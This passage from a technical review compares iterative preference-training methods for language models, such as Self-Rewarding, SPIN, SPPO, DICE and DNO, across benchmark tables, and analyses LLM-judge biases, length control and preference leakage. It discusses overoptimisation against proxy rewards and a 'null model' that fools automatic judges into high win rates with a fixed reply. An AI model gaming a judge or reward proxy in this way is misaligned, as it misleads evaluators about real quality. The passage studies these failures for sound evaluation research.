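Yuan and colleagues ran the loop on Llama 2 70B, producing three models, one before preference training and one after each of the two rounds. The models' win rate against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2.0 rose from 9.94% to 15.38% and then to 20.44%. With GPT-4 as the judge, the third model beat the second on 47.7% of 256 other prompts and lost on 12.5%, with ties on the rest. Blind comparisons on 50 prompts, judged by the paper's own authors, also favoured the later models. Answers more than doubled in length across the three models, which Yuan and colleagues acknowledge may have contributed to the gains.

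The models' results on nine standard tasks look quite different. Natural Questions requires short factual answers, and Social IQA is a multiple-choice test about social situations. The supervised baseline is Llama 2 70B fine-tuned on the human-written answers but not the grading examples.

| Task | Pretrained Llama 2 | Supervised baseline | First model | Second model | Third model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
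| ARC-Challenge | 57.40 | 55.97 | 57.51 | 54.51 | 53.13 |
| HellaSwag | 85.30 | 85.17 | 84.99 | 84.27 | 83.29 |
| GSM8K | 56.80 | 50.72 | 60.27 | 59.29 | 57.70 |
| MMLU | 68.90 | 69.76 | 69.34 | 69.31 | 69.37 |
| Natural Questions | 25.30 | 34.35 | 35.48 | 33.07 | 31.86 |
| Average of the five above | 58.7 | 59.2 | 61.5 | 60.1 | 59.1 |
| ARC-Easy | 80.20 | 76.49 | 78.14 | 74.84 | 72.35 |
| Social IQA | 50.70 | 51.48 | 53.02 | 51.23 | 49.28 |
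| PIQA | 82.80 | 82.59 | 82.92 | 81.94 | 80.79 |
| OpenBookQA | 60.20 | 57.80 | 57.60 | 57.60 | 58.40 |
| Average of all nine | 63.1 | 62.7 | 64.4 | 62.9 | 61.8 |

The first five tasks appear in the main text of the paper and the other four only in its appendix. For the third model, the five-task average is

$$\frac{53.13 + 83.29 + 57.70 + 69.37 + 31.86}{5} = 59.07$$

This result is 2.4 points below the first model, 0.1 below the supervised baseline and 0.3 above the pretrained model. One could report it as a decline, no change or a slight gain, depending on the comparison.

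The third model's average score on the five tasks is lower than the first model's. The first model is the right baseline for the claim at issue because it alone differs from the third by exactly the two rounds of training on self-generated data. Yuan and colleagues compare the later models with the pretrained model and the supervised baseline, and conclude that performance mostly held steady. That fairly describes those two comparisons on the five tasks, but neither isolates preference training, because the pretrained model had not been trained on human-written answers and the supervised baseline had not been trained on the grading examples.

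The small gain over the pretrained model also comes entirely from Natural Questions. On the other four tasks, the third model is 1.2 points behind the pretrained model. Supervised fine-tuning raised the Natural Questions score from 25.30 to 34.35, and each round of preference training then lowered it.

The first model is a hard baseline to beat mainly because of its GSM8K score. Adding the grading examples to the supervised data raised that score by 9.6 points, from 50.72 to 60.27. Each example contains a short justification followed by a grade, which may have taught the model to reason in writing before giving an answer. The gain came before the loop began, so a comparison with the supervised baseline would wrongly attribute it to the loop.

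The choice of baseline matters less across all nine tasks, where the third model scores 2.6 points below the first, 0.9 below the supervised baseline and 1.3 below the pretrained model. The published scores have no error bars and come from a single training sequence, so small differences on one task mean little. But seven of the nine scores fell in the first round of preference training and again in the second, which would be surprising if the changes were only noise.

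### Why the tasks did not follow the win rate

Yuan and colleagues attribute these results to training that had little to do with the tasks. Both the seed data and the generated prompts came from Open Assistant, a collection of requests to a chat assistant, so they expected scores to stay about the same or drop. They note that earlier work on human feedback found similar losses, and suggest drawing prompts from a wider range of datasets.

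The chat results fit this explanation. On AlpacaEval, the win rate rose in most categories but not in mathematics and logical reasoning. MT-Bench is a set of 80 multi-turn questions that GPT-4 grades out of 10. Between the first and third models, the average MT-Bench score rose from 3.83 to 4.17 for mathematics, coding and reasoning, and from 8.55 to 9.10 for the other categories. On the reasoning questions alone, the third model scored 4.80, below the supervised baseline's 5.30. Yuan and colleagues conclude that their training "mainly allows the models to better utilize their existing knowledge".

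Their appendix gives a second explanation, which concerns scoring. On ARC-Challenge, HellaSwag, Social IQA, PIQA and OpenBookQA, the model only ranks the given options by likelihood, which is far from what the training optimised. That could explain some of the decline, but not the lower scores on GSM8K and Natural Questions, which require written answers.

If the explanation about prompts is correct, the decline is not a serious objection to using the method to train a chat assistant, but it does weaken the win rate as evidence of broad improvement. A model that improves only on the kinds of answers it was trained to give has generalised to new prompts, and perhaps to a similar collection of chat requests, but not to new tasks.

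A better sign of transfer in the paper is that the models improved at judging answers. Yuan and colleagues measured how often each model ranked two answers in the same order as people had. Agreement rose from 78.7% for the first model to 80.4% and 81.7% for the next two, although the loop added no new grading examples. Grading is a different task from answering, so this is a modest improvement in a skill the loop did not train directly. The seed examples had a larger effect: they had already raised agreement from 65.1% to 78.7%, and the test rankings came from the same dataset as those examples.

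### SPIN: large gains on two tasks

SPIN has a much stronger record on standard tasks. Chen and colleagues started from a Mistral 7B model already fine-tuned on UltraChat, then trained it for four rounds to prefer UltraChat's answers to its own. They tested it on the six tasks of the Open LLM Leaderboard.

| Task | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 60.41 | 63.40 | 65.19 | 65.96 | 65.87 |
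| TruthfulQA | 43.73 | 49.18 | 55.17 | 54.91 | 54.90 |
| Winogrande | 74.19 | 72.69 | 72.30 | 73.56 | 73.72 |
| GSM8K | 26.76 | 35.10 | 35.78 | 38.06 | 38.97 |
| HellaSwag | 82.85 | 84.38 | 84.96 | 85.41 | 85.54 |
| MMLU | 60.92 | 60.03 | 59.34 | 59.93 | 59.99 |
| Average | 58.14 | 60.80 | 62.12 | 62.97 | 63.16 |

The average score across the six tasks rose by 5 points and was highest after the last round. GSM8K gained 12.2 points and TruthfulQA 11.2, together accounting for 78% of the total gain. The other four tasks gained 1.7 points on average, although Winogrande and MMLU ended slightly below where they started. TruthfulQA reached its highest score in the second round and then stayed level.

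The table begins with a fine-tuned model, and fine-tuning on chat data can damage arithmetic. For example, plain supervised training lowered Llama 2 70B's GSM8K score from 56.80 to 50.72. Part of SPIN's gain on GSM8K may therefore be the recovery of a skill that Mistral 7B had before fine-tuning. A score for the pretrained model would help to settle this.

As a control, Chen and colleagues gave the starting model one more epoch of ordinary fine-tuning on UltraChat, and its average score fell from 58.14 to 57.23. More training on the same answers was evidently not enough to raise the score, so the contrast with the model's own answers contributed something. This is good evidence that self-generated answers can be useful as negative examples, but weaker evidence for self-improvement, because the preferred answers in every round came from GPT-3.5 Turbo.

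Training the same starting model with DPO on about 62,000 preference pairs graded by GPT-4 gave an average of 61.31, slightly above SPIN's first round and below its second. Applying DPO with those pairs to the final SPIN model raised its average further, from 63.16 to 64.05. TruthfulQA and Winogrande scores improved by 5.2 and 4.3 points, while GSM8K fell by 1.0. So the model could still improve by learning from new preferences after SPIN's gains ran out.

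The changes over the first three rounds were smaller on tasks outside the leaderboard. OpenBookQA rose from 45.4 to 47.6, and a test of causal judgement from 56.15 to 59.36. A test of sports knowledge fell from 96.0 to 94.4. The score on formal fallacies, where the model decides whether an argument is valid, rose from 49.6 to 51.2, about what guessing would achieve.

### SPPO: which round, and which model?

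The SPPO paper uses the same six tasks and reports three rounds of training on each of two models, Mistral 7B Instruct and Llama 3 8B Instruct. Each round used about 20,000 new prompts.

| Task | Mistral: start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Llama 3: start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 63.65 | 65.02 | 65.53 | 65.36 | 62.29 | 63.82 | 64.93 | 65.19 |
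| TruthfulQA | 66.85 | 69.40 | 69.55 | 69.97 | 51.65 | 54.96 | 56.48 | 58.04 |
| Winogrande | 77.98 | 77.82 | 77.03 | 76.80 | 76.09 | 76.40 | 76.87 | 77.11 |
| GSM8K | 41.93 | 43.82 | 44.35 | 42.68 | 75.89 | 75.44 | 75.13 | 74.91 |
| HellaSwag | 84.89 | 85.11 | 85.29 | 85.16 | 78.73 | 79.80 | 80.39 | 80.86 |
| MMLU | 59.15 | 58.84 | 58.72 | 58.45 | 65.59 | 65.65 | 65.67 | 65.60 |
| Average | 65.74 | 66.67 | 66.75 | 66.40 | 68.37 | 69.35 | 69.91 | 70.29 |

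The second-round Mistral model has the highest task average, 66.75, only a point above the starting model. The third-round model has the highest length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, 28.53%, but a slightly lower task average of 66.40. Scores on Winogrande and MMLU fell in every round.

The Llama 3 results are better. The average across the six tasks rose in all three rounds and ended 1.9 points above the start, while the length-controlled win rate rose from 22.92% to 38.77%. Even here, TruthfulQA accounts for 56% of the gain in the average, and the GSM8K score fell slightly in each round.

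Without TruthfulQA, a test of popular misconceptions, SPIN's gain in average score falls from 5.0 points to 3.8, SPPO's gain on Llama 3 from 1.9 to 1.0, and SPPO's third-round gain on Mistral from 0.7 to 0.2. The evidence here of broad improvement from SPPO therefore relies heavily on one test.

### Did SPPO avoid overoptimisation?

Overoptimisation means continuing to train against a proxy, here the preference model PairRM, after an independent measure of quality has stopped rising or begun to fall. SPPO's developers argue that their training avoided this. They point out that when the final Mistral model wrote 16 answers to each prompt and PairRM picked one, the length-controlled win rate rose from 28.53% to 32.13%. If the model had learned mainly to exploit PairRM's mistakes, choosing answers with PairRM should have stopped helping.

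The test is reasonable for chat, but a model can pass it and still have lost other skills. A Mistral model that the company Snorkel had trained with iterative DPO and PairRM gained almost exactly as much from the same procedure, from 26.39% to 29.97%. That model scored 36.77 on GSM8K, while the model it started from scored 41.93.

The SPPO paper also reports its own iterative DPO run for comparison, using the same base model and judge. PairRM ranked each new DPO model above the previous one. But the length-controlled win rate fell from 24.23% to 22.30% in the third round, and the six-task average fell in every round, from 65.74 at the start to 65.62, 65.38 and 64.52. Most of the decline in the average came from GSM8K, which dropped to 32.30 by the end. This run fits the definition of overoptimisation well.

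SPPO itself did much better than that. Its win rate was still rising in the third round on both base models, and so was its task average on Llama 3. On Mistral, the task average had already fallen by 0.35 points. Most of this came from a 1.67-point drop on GSM8K, which is 22 of the test's 1,319 problems and could plausibly be due to chance. The claim that SPPO avoided overoptimisation is well supported for chat answers over three rounds, but unproven for other tasks. SPPO's developers note that leaderboard scores declined in the later Mistral rounds, and suggest that aligning with PairRM's preferences may not improve general performance and could even harm it.

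### The same four tasks across methods

The papers average over different sets of benchmarks, so their averages are hard to compare. But every set includes ARC-Challenge, HellaSwag, GSM8K and MMLU. The next table gives the change on each of these four, in points, from just before preference training to after the last round.

| Task | Self-Rewarding, Llama 2 70B | SPPO, Mistral 7B | SPPO, Llama 3 8B | SPIN, Mistral 7B |
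|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | −4.4 | +1.7 | +2.9 | +5.5 |
| HellaSwag | −1.7 | +0.3 | +2.1 | +2.7 |
| GSM8K | −2.6 | +0.8 | −1.0 | +12.2 |
| MMLU | 0.0 | −0.7 | 0.0 | −0.9 |
| Average | −2.2 | +0.5 | +1.0 | +4.9 |

Scores on MMLU, the broadest test of knowledge in the group, moved by less than a point in every run. One would expect this if preference training changes how a model uses its knowledge without adding any.

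The change in average score also increases with the amount of outside help. The average fell in the loop where the model graded its own answers, rose slightly in the loop with a small outside judge, and rose most in the loop where a stronger model supplied the preferred answers. With only four runs, this pattern is suggestive at best. The models differ in size and age, the training prompts came from different collections, and SPIN started from a much lower GSM8K score than the others. A far better test would change only the source of the preferred answers or labels and keep the model and prompts fixed.

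### Plateaus after two or three rounds

In these experiments, the gains from training a model on its own answers usually shrank quickly as the process was repeated. SPIN's average score rose by 2.66 points in the first round, then by 1.32, 0.85 and 0.19 in the next three. Chen and colleagues interpret this as the model approaching a limit, which agrees with their proof that SPIN cannot improve the model further once its answers match the dataset's.

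The training settings complicate that reading. Chen and colleagues cut the learning rate to a fifth of its earlier value for the last two rounds, and raised $\beta$ from 0.1 to 5 in the final one. At $\beta = 5$, a 1.3-fold rise in the odds of the preferred answer lowers the loss as much as a millionfold rise does at $\beta = 0.1$. The loss in the last round could therefore fall with little change to the model, so the gain of 0.19 is weak evidence of what further training could have achieved. The slowdown between the first and second rounds is more informative, because both used the same learning rate and $\beta$.

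Gains from DICE, the loop that scores answers by the change in the model's probabilities, slowed in a similar way. Chen and colleagues, a different group from SPIN's, used DICE to train two base models for two rounds and reported judge-based results on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, a set of 500 technical queries.

| Base model | Benchmark | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | 12.69 | 19.03 | 20.71 |
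| Zephyr 7B | Arena-Hard | 10.17 | 18.15 | 18.45 |
| Llama 3 8B | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | 18.20 | 25.08 | 27.55 |
| Llama 3 8B | Arena-Hard | 22.32 | 33.52 | 39.13 |

The second-round gain was smaller in all four cases, and on Arena-Hard the Zephyr model barely improved. The DICE paper lists the lack of continued improvement beyond three iterations as a limitation and calls it an open problem for the field. Both benchmarks test chat answers, so these scores do not show whether skills on other tasks levelled off at the same time.

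In DICE, repeating the loop with fresh answers from the current model still worked better than reusing old data, particularly for Zephyr. When DPO continued on the original GPT-4-labelled pairs instead, the Zephyr model's length-controlled win rate rose to 13.40% in the first round and then fell to 4.96%. The Llama model improved slowly, reaching 21.04% after two rounds.

The DICE experiments also included a version of self-rewarding in which the model graded its own answers from written instructions. On Zephyr, the length-controlled win rate rose to 15.36% and then fell to 14.14%. On Llama 3, it rose to 20.30% and then 21.80%. These results are much weaker than the steady climb Yuan and colleagues reported for their 70-billion-parameter model, although the earlier figures were not corrected for length. Zephyr and Llama 3 were also smaller models with no special training as judges. The DICE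 researchers suspect that whole-number grades from 0 to 5 are too coarse to separate answers that are all fairly good.

An experiment by Yuan and colleagues supports that suspicion. When they left out the grading examples, their model's scores typically converged on 4 out of 5, and sometimes it failed to give a score in the required format. Because the loop discards ties, only 541 usable pairs remained for the first round and 429 for the second, compared with several thousand per round in the main experiment. The models still improved on the supervised baseline, but they lagged far behind those trained with the grading examples.

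## When does a higher win rate from an automatic judge mean a better model?

The clearest gains in the Self-Rewarding and DICE experiments were in win rates judged by a version of GPT-4. A higher win rate directly shows only that this judge picks the new model's answers more often. Whether it also means the model is better depends on which features of an answer affect the judge's choices, and on whether training had already steered the model towards answers the same judge tends to pick.

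### How the benchmarks work

AlpacaEval 2.0, Arena-Hard and MT-Bench all use a language model in place of human raters. AlpacaEval's judge reads a request and two answers, one from the model under test and one that GPT-4 Turbo wrote in advance, and gives a probability that the tested model's answer is better. The win rate is the average of these probabilities over 805 requests. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) describes the requests as representative of what people typed into the web demo of Alpaca, an early chatbot. AlpacaEval randomises the order of the two answers because judges tend to favour one position.

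Arena-Hard takes its prompts from Chatbot Arena, a public website where people put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. *Replacing Judges with Juries* (2024) describes it as a "hard" subset of 500 of these prompts, on which GPT-4 compares each answer with one from a different version of GPT-4. On MT-Bench, the judge grades each response without comparing it with another. The table gives the settings used in *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (Zheng, Pang and colleagues, 2024), with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge throughout.

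| Benchmark | Prompts | Comparison answer | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | 805 | GPT-4 Turbo | win rate, raw or length-controlled |
| Arena-Hard | 500 | GPT-4-0314, an older GPT-4 | win rate |
| MT-Bench | 80 | none | grade from 1 to 10 |

A judge may prefer some answers for their quality, such as correctness, and others for their style, such as lists or a certain tone. Training on that judge's labels makes both kinds of feature more common in the model's answers. Both then raise the model's score in a test with the same judge, and the score doesn't separate them. Published methods differ in how exposed they are to this problem. A GPT-4 judge is a fairly independent check on SPPO, which takes its labels from PairRM, but not on DICE, whose labels trace back to GPT-4.

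### Longer answers

Judges' preference for long answers is the best measured of these biases. Dubois and colleagues asked several models to answer AlpacaEval's requests either as concisely as possible or in as much detail as possible. Claude 2.1 won 9.2% of its comparisons when told to be concise and 24.4% when told to be detailed. In Yuan and colleagues' experiments, two rounds of self-rewarding training raised Llama 2 70B's win rate by 10.5 points, and its average answer grew from 1,092 characters to 2,552. This doesn't prove that length caused the gain, but an instruction about length can change the score more than that training did.

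The length-controlled win rate is an estimate of what the score would be if both answers had the same length. To compute it, Dubois and colleagues fit a logistic regression to the judge's decisions:

$$P(\text{model } m \text{ beats baseline } b) = \sigma\left(\theta_m - \theta_b + \phi_{m,b} \tanh\left(\frac{\Delta}{s}\right) + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\gamma_x\right)$$

The $\theta$ terms represent the general strength of the two models. $\Delta$ is the difference in length between their answers, $s$ is the standard deviation of that difference across prompts, and $\phi_{m,b}$ is the estimated effect of length. The tanh function flattens out, so a very long answer gains little over a long one. The last term allows for the difficulty of prompt $x$. After fitting the regression, the program sets the length term to zero and averages the predictions:

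$$\text{length-controlled win rate} = 100 \cdot \mathbb{E}_x\big[\sigma(\theta_m - \theta_b + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\gamma_x)\big]$$

For example, take a prompt where the difficulty term is zero, $\theta_m - \theta_b = -0.4$ and $\phi_{m,b} = 1$. If the model's answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's, the length term is $\tanh(1) = 0.76$ and the predicted chance of winning is $\sigma(0.36)$, or 59%. Without the length term, that chance is $\sigma(-0.4)$, or 40%.

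Correcting for length removes much of the effect of telling a model to be brief or wordy. Depending on the instruction, GPT-4 Turbo's raw win rate against its own standard answers ranged from 22.9% to 64.3%, but its length-controlled win rate ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6%. The correction also changed rankings on the March 2024 leaderboard. Claude 3 Opus rose from 29.0% to 40.4%, while Snorkel's Mistral model, which used the best of 16 sampled answers, fell from 34.9% to 30.0% and lost eight places.

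But *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out that the regression can separate length from quality only if each model has written both long and short answers, which AlpacaEval does not check. If nearly every answer is much longer than the baseline's, the data contain almost no comparisons at equal length and the regression has to extrapolate. Dubois and colleagues also penalise large values of $\phi$, to stop people from gaming the correction by cutting off their weak answers. When the data cannot separate a model's strength from its wordiness, this penalty makes the regression attribute more of the model's wins to strength, so a uniformly wordy model could keep some credit for its length.

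Repeated preference training can produce answers of that kind. *Iterative Length-Regularized Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) trained a 7-billion-parameter chat model for three rounds, with a 34-billion-parameter reward model choosing the winners. Without any control on length, the average answer reached about 5,600 characters, nearly three times the length of GPT-4's. The paper reports a length-controlled win rate of only 12% by the third round, far below the raw win rate, but its results table gives iterative DPO 45.5% length-controlled and 57.6% raw. It does not reconcile these figures. The length-controlled rate is well below the raw one in both cases, but the size of the gap is uncertain.

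Their remedy, iLR-DPO, adds a length term to the DPO loss:

$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[h(y_w) - h(y_l)] + \alpha\,(|y_w| - |y_l|)\big)$$

where $|y|$ is the number of tokens in an answer and $\alpha = 0.02$. If the preferred answer is 100 tokens longer, the new term adds 2 inside the logistic function. The pair then begins with a loss of 0.127, where plain DPO would give 0.693, and has much less influence on training. Pairs with a shorter winner have more influence. With this penalty from the second round onwards, answers stayed at around 2,000 characters, and the length-controlled win rate rose from 17.7% before training to 50.5%, level with GPT-4 Turbo.

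Results on the other benchmarks did not confirm that the model had caught up with GPT-4. On Arena-Hard, where the opponent is an older GPT-4, it scored 20.7%. One round of ordinary DPO had given 22.1%, so the later rounds brought no gain there, although they raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval by about 21 points. If a conclusion about chat quality depends on which prompts are used, it is a weak basis for claims about other tasks.

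### Judges that can be fooled

Zheng and colleagues tested how far someone could deliberately inflate these scores. They built a "null model" that answers every prompt with the same text, which they designed to confuse the judge. Although no human reader would have preferred its output, the model achieved a length-controlled win rate of 86.5% on AlpacaEval 2.0, a win rate of 83.0% on Arena-Hard and a score of 9.55 out of 10 on MT-Bench.

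This was a deliberate attack, and ordinary training is unlikely to produce such a text by accident. Fixed replies containing only a request for a high rating or self-praise won less than 1% of comparisons on AlpacaEval. The result therefore gives no reason to suspect that any particular trained model got its score this way, but it does show that a high score alone is not proof of quality. Length control did not prevent the attack, and it raised the win rate above the raw 76.9% because the text was short.

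### Preference leakage

A judge can also favour a model because the two have a common source, a bias known as preference leakage. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) measured it with GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B. Each wrote answers to the same 30,000 prompts. Li and colleagues then fine-tuned a separate copy of a small pretrained model, called a student, on each set of answers. The three large models then judged the students against each other on Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2.0.

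If one student were simply better, every judge should agree about it. Leakage appears as disagreement, with each judge favouring its own student. For two teachers $i$ and $j$, let $W_{ij}$ be the win rate that judge $j$ gives to student $i$. The leakage score is

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{W_{ii} - A_{ij}}{A_{ij}} + \frac{W_{jj} - A_{ji}}{A_{ji}}\right), \qquad A_{ij} = \frac{W_{ii} + W_{ij}}{2}$$

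The score measures how far each student's win rate with its own teacher as judge exceeds its average win rate across the two judges, as a percentage of that average. If each judge gives its own student 62% of wins and the other student 38%, the average is 50% and the score is 12/50, or 24%.

With Mistral 7B as the student, the score was 23.6% for GPT-4o and Gemini, 16.4% for Llama and Gemini, and −0.1% for GPT-4o and Llama. The corresponding scores for a 14-billion-parameter Qwen student were similar, at 27.9%, 21.9% and 1.7%. The near-zero results might mean that GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 are not biased towards their own students, or that the two models prefer similar answers. In the second case, replacing one with the other as judge would not remove the bias.

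Using a related judge reduced leakage but did not remove it. When GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro judged students of GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash, the leakage score was 8.9%. With the older GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro as judges, it was 2.8%. Part of the effect comes from presentation. In an experiment with a newer Gemini judge, Li and colleagues had another model rewrite the answers to remove their distinctive style while keeping the content, and the score for GPT-4o and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%.

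Most of these scores come from students that copied a teacher's text. In many preference loops, the outside model only chooses between answers that others wrote. When Li and colleagues used DPO to train students on each teacher's choices, the score was 5.2%, against 23.6% for copying. This suggests that training on a judge's choices passes on much less of its taste than training on its full answers, at least after a single stage. Repeated rounds could increase the effect. In *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2025) tracked features such as tone, style and informativeness, and found that models drifted further from the original mix of human preferences as the rounds went on.

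### When the teacher marks the test

The main runs of Direct Nash Optimization (DNO) by Tsai and colleagues have most of these problems. GPT-4o was the teacher in training, judged the final test, and wrote one of the two sets of comparison answers. GPT-4-0613, an older model, wrote the other set. The test used AlpacaEval's 805 prompts, but the scores cannot be compared with those on the public leaderboard because the judge and opponents were different.

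| Model | Length-controlled, against GPT-4o | Raw, against GPT-4o | Length-controlled, against GPT-4-0613 | Characters per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, start | 31.71 | 35.51 | 49.64 | 2,237 |
| Round 1 | 39.01 | 43.04 | 61.44 | 3,281 |
| Round 2 | 41.57 | 44.66 | 64.87 | 3,626 |
| Round 3 | 45.32 | 48.26 | 70.18 | 3,786 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, for comparison | 41.40 | 39.94 | 55.23 | 1,873 |
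| Mistral 7B, start | 6.77 | 5.47 | 18.40 | 1,375 |
| Round 1 | 9.94 | 10.64 | 33.62 | 2,424 |
| Round 2 | 13.62 | 13.45 | 38.67 | 5,365 |
| Round 3 | 18.44 | 18.53 | 38.20 | 7,506 |

After three rounds of training, the 8-billion-parameter Llama scored higher than a Llama with nearly nine times as many parameters that had not had this training. The result is less impressive than it sounds, because the two models' answers were never compared directly and only the smaller model had trained on GPT-4o's answers and grades. Their raw win rates against GPT-4o were also just 4.4 points apart before training, so this test barely measures the advantages of a much larger model. Tsai and colleagues mention that a SimPO-trained Llama 3 8B had also overtaken the 70B version on the public leaderboard, and conclude that such a result is not by itself evidence of a better algorithm.

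To see how much the gains depended on GPT-4o's grades, Tsai and colleagues repeated the training with openly released graders from each student's own family, Llama 3.1 70B for the Llama student and Mistral Large for the Mistral student. Against GPT-4o, the Llama student kept 62% of its gain in length-controlled win rate, reaching 40.13%, and the Mistral student kept 82%, reaching 16.30%. Against GPT-4-0613, the Llama student kept only 45%, while the Mistral student did as well as it had with GPT-4o's grades.

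Most of the gain against GPT-4o therefore did not require GPT-4o's grades. The rest may have been lost because the grading was worse, or because it had come from matching GPT-4o's preferences, and the experiment cannot distinguish these explanations. GPT-4o also still judged the test. Tsai and colleagues did not record which model wrote the teacher's answers in these runs, so the students may still have learned from GPT-4o's text.

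Length is a further problem, especially for Mistral, whose answers grew more than fivefold, to 7,506 characters. They were several times as long as GPT-4o's usual answers to these prompts, yet the length-controlled and raw win rates were almost identical. Either longer answers no longer raised the win rate, or the regression could not measure the effect of length.

Two of the Llama runs that tested variations of the method show how unpredictable the correction can be. In one, the teacher's answer always counted as the winner, and in the other, the student wrote only one answer per prompt.

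| Run | Characters per answer | Raw win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher always preferred | 3,207 | 41.99 | 35.17 |
| One student answer per prompt | 3,251 | 39.68 | 44.90 |

The average lengths are nearly equal, but the correction lowers one score by 6.8 points and raises the other by 5.2, reversing the order of the two runs. This can happen because the regression estimates a separate length effect for each model. If a model's longest answers ramble and lose, for instance, the regression estimates that length hurts that model and raises its score to compensate. That adjustment may be reasonable, but nobody has checked it for these runs. The same uncertainty affects the tests of which parts of DNO matter. When Tsai and colleagues removed the teacher's answers from training, the length-controlled win rate against GPT-4o fell by 6.9 points, but the raw win rate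 fell by only 0.9.

Tsai and colleagues acknowledge the limits of their experiments. They trained each configuration once, so they do not know how much the results would vary between runs. Switching between two learning rates changed win rates by 5 to 10 points, and if they chose the rate using the reported test, the scores are somewhat too high. They had no human raters and ran no standard task benchmarks. All the experiments date from the second half of 2024, and GPT-4o is no longer a leading judge. The results are good evidence that DNO raises a model's win rate when GPT-4o is the judge, but they do not show whether the model improved at anything besides chat.

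### How well judges agree with people

The main argument for automatic judges is that their rankings closely match human ones. Across 38 models, Dubois and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.98 between length-controlled AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena, up from 0.94 without length control. *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024) reports 98.6% agreement between Arena-Hard and Chatbot Arena. On individual answers, *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) found that strong judges agreed with people more than 80% of the time, about as often as human experts agreed with each other.

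A judge's bias towards its own model family does not necessarily change how it ranks models. Dubois and colleagues ranked five models with GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Opus and Mistral Large as judges, and all three produced the same order. Mistral Large's win rate was 45.5% when it judged itself and 32.7% when GPT-4 Turbo was the judge, but it ranked third with either judge. In the Self-Rewarding experiment, blind human comparisons showed the same trend as GPT-4's judgements.

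This evidence supports using the benchmarks to rank chat models that differ widely in quality. Comparing successive versions of one model is harder, and errors in such close comparisons barely lower a correlation computed over a whole leaderboard. For example, swapping first with second, third with fourth, and so on in a perfect ranking of 38 models makes all 19 of those comparisons wrong but leaves the rank correlation at 0.996. The published correlations were also measured with the default judge, and mostly on models that had not trained on its preferences. Tsai and colleagues note that nobody has established the 0.98 figure for their own set-up.

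A judge can also agree with people without being accurate. Dubois and colleagues caution that Chatbot Arena's users may respond to surface features more than to factual correctness, and people somewhat prefer long answers too. *JudgeBench* (2024) tests judges on pairs with one objectively correct answer and one wrong one. GPT-4o, using Arena-Hard's judging instructions, picked the correct answer between 51% and 75% of the time, depending on the subject, where guessing would give 50%. The pairs are deliberately difficult, so a judge will do better on easy questions. But on hard ones, a model's accuracy could rise or fall without changing its win rate much.

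The iLR-DPO experiment is an example of the second case. Liu and colleagues also ran the six tasks of the Open LLM Leaderboard after each round.

| Stage | Length-controlled win rate | GSM8K | Six-task average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 17.7 | 72.02 | 69.65 |
| Round 1 | 29.4 | 73.69 | 69.89 |
| Round 2 | 42.1 | 66.41 | 69.02 |
| Round 3 | 50.5 | 65.81 | 68.71 |

The first round used answers from an existing dataset, and the model wrote its own in the two later rounds. Over those two rounds, the win rate rose by 21 points while the score on GSM8K, the arithmetic test, fell by 7.9 points, or about 104 problems, which is too many to attribute to chance in the scoring. ARC-Challenge and TruthfulQA each improved by about 2.5 points, so the decline was not general, and Liu and colleagues describe the changes on most other tasks as minor.

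## Why can the reward model's score rise while held-out tasks do not improve?

Two kinds of failure can make the reward model's score rise while held-out scores stay flat or fall. In a scoring failure, the proxy reward (the number that training maximises) diverges from real quality on the training prompts, so the model gets worse even on those prompts. In a transfer failure, the proxy ranks the training answers correctly, but the behaviour it rewards does not help on other tasks. A more accurate reward model can fix a scoring failure but not a transfer failure, which requires different training prompts.

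An independent measure of quality on new prompts similar to those used in training can distinguish a faulty reward model from a failure to transfer. If quality falls on these prompts, the reward model is at fault. If quality rises but other tasks do not improve, the training gains were too narrow to transfer. The self-rewarding experiment on Llama 2 70B looks like a transfer failure, since people in blind comparisons preferred the later models' chat answers while most task scores fell.

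### Four answers and a flawed score

Suppose a model writes four answers to an arithmetic question, and a reward model scores each by adding its amount of detail to three times its correctness.

| Answer | Correctness | Detail | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| B | 1 | 4 | 7 |
| C | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| D | 0 | 8 | 8 |

Several of the loops described earlier pair the highest-scoring answer with the lowest. Here that means preferring D, which is wrong, to A, which is correct. If the model then learns to write only answers like D, the average score rises from 6.5 to 8 and accuracy falls from 50% to zero.

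Between two equally detailed answers, one correct and one not, the reward model would always score the correct one higher. But detail affects the scores more in this sample, because correctness can add at most 3 points, while the most detailed answer gains 6 over the least detailed. With a weight of 5 on correctness, answers A to D would score 7, 9, 6 and 8, and the selection rule would correctly select B as preferred and C as rejected. The score would still rank D above A, but that mistake would no longer enter the training data. The damage from a flawed scorer therefore depends on which answers the model samples and which of them the rule selects.

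Now suppose that the request is for travel advice, all four answers are correct, and readers want as much detail as they can get. The scores become 5, 7, 9 and 11. Training on this ranking improves the model's travel advice. But learning to add detail has little effect on which option the model ranks highest in a science exam, and in arithmetic a longer answer gives more chances for error. The held-out scores therefore don't improve, even though the reward model ranked the answers correctly.

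### How the gold reward rises and falls

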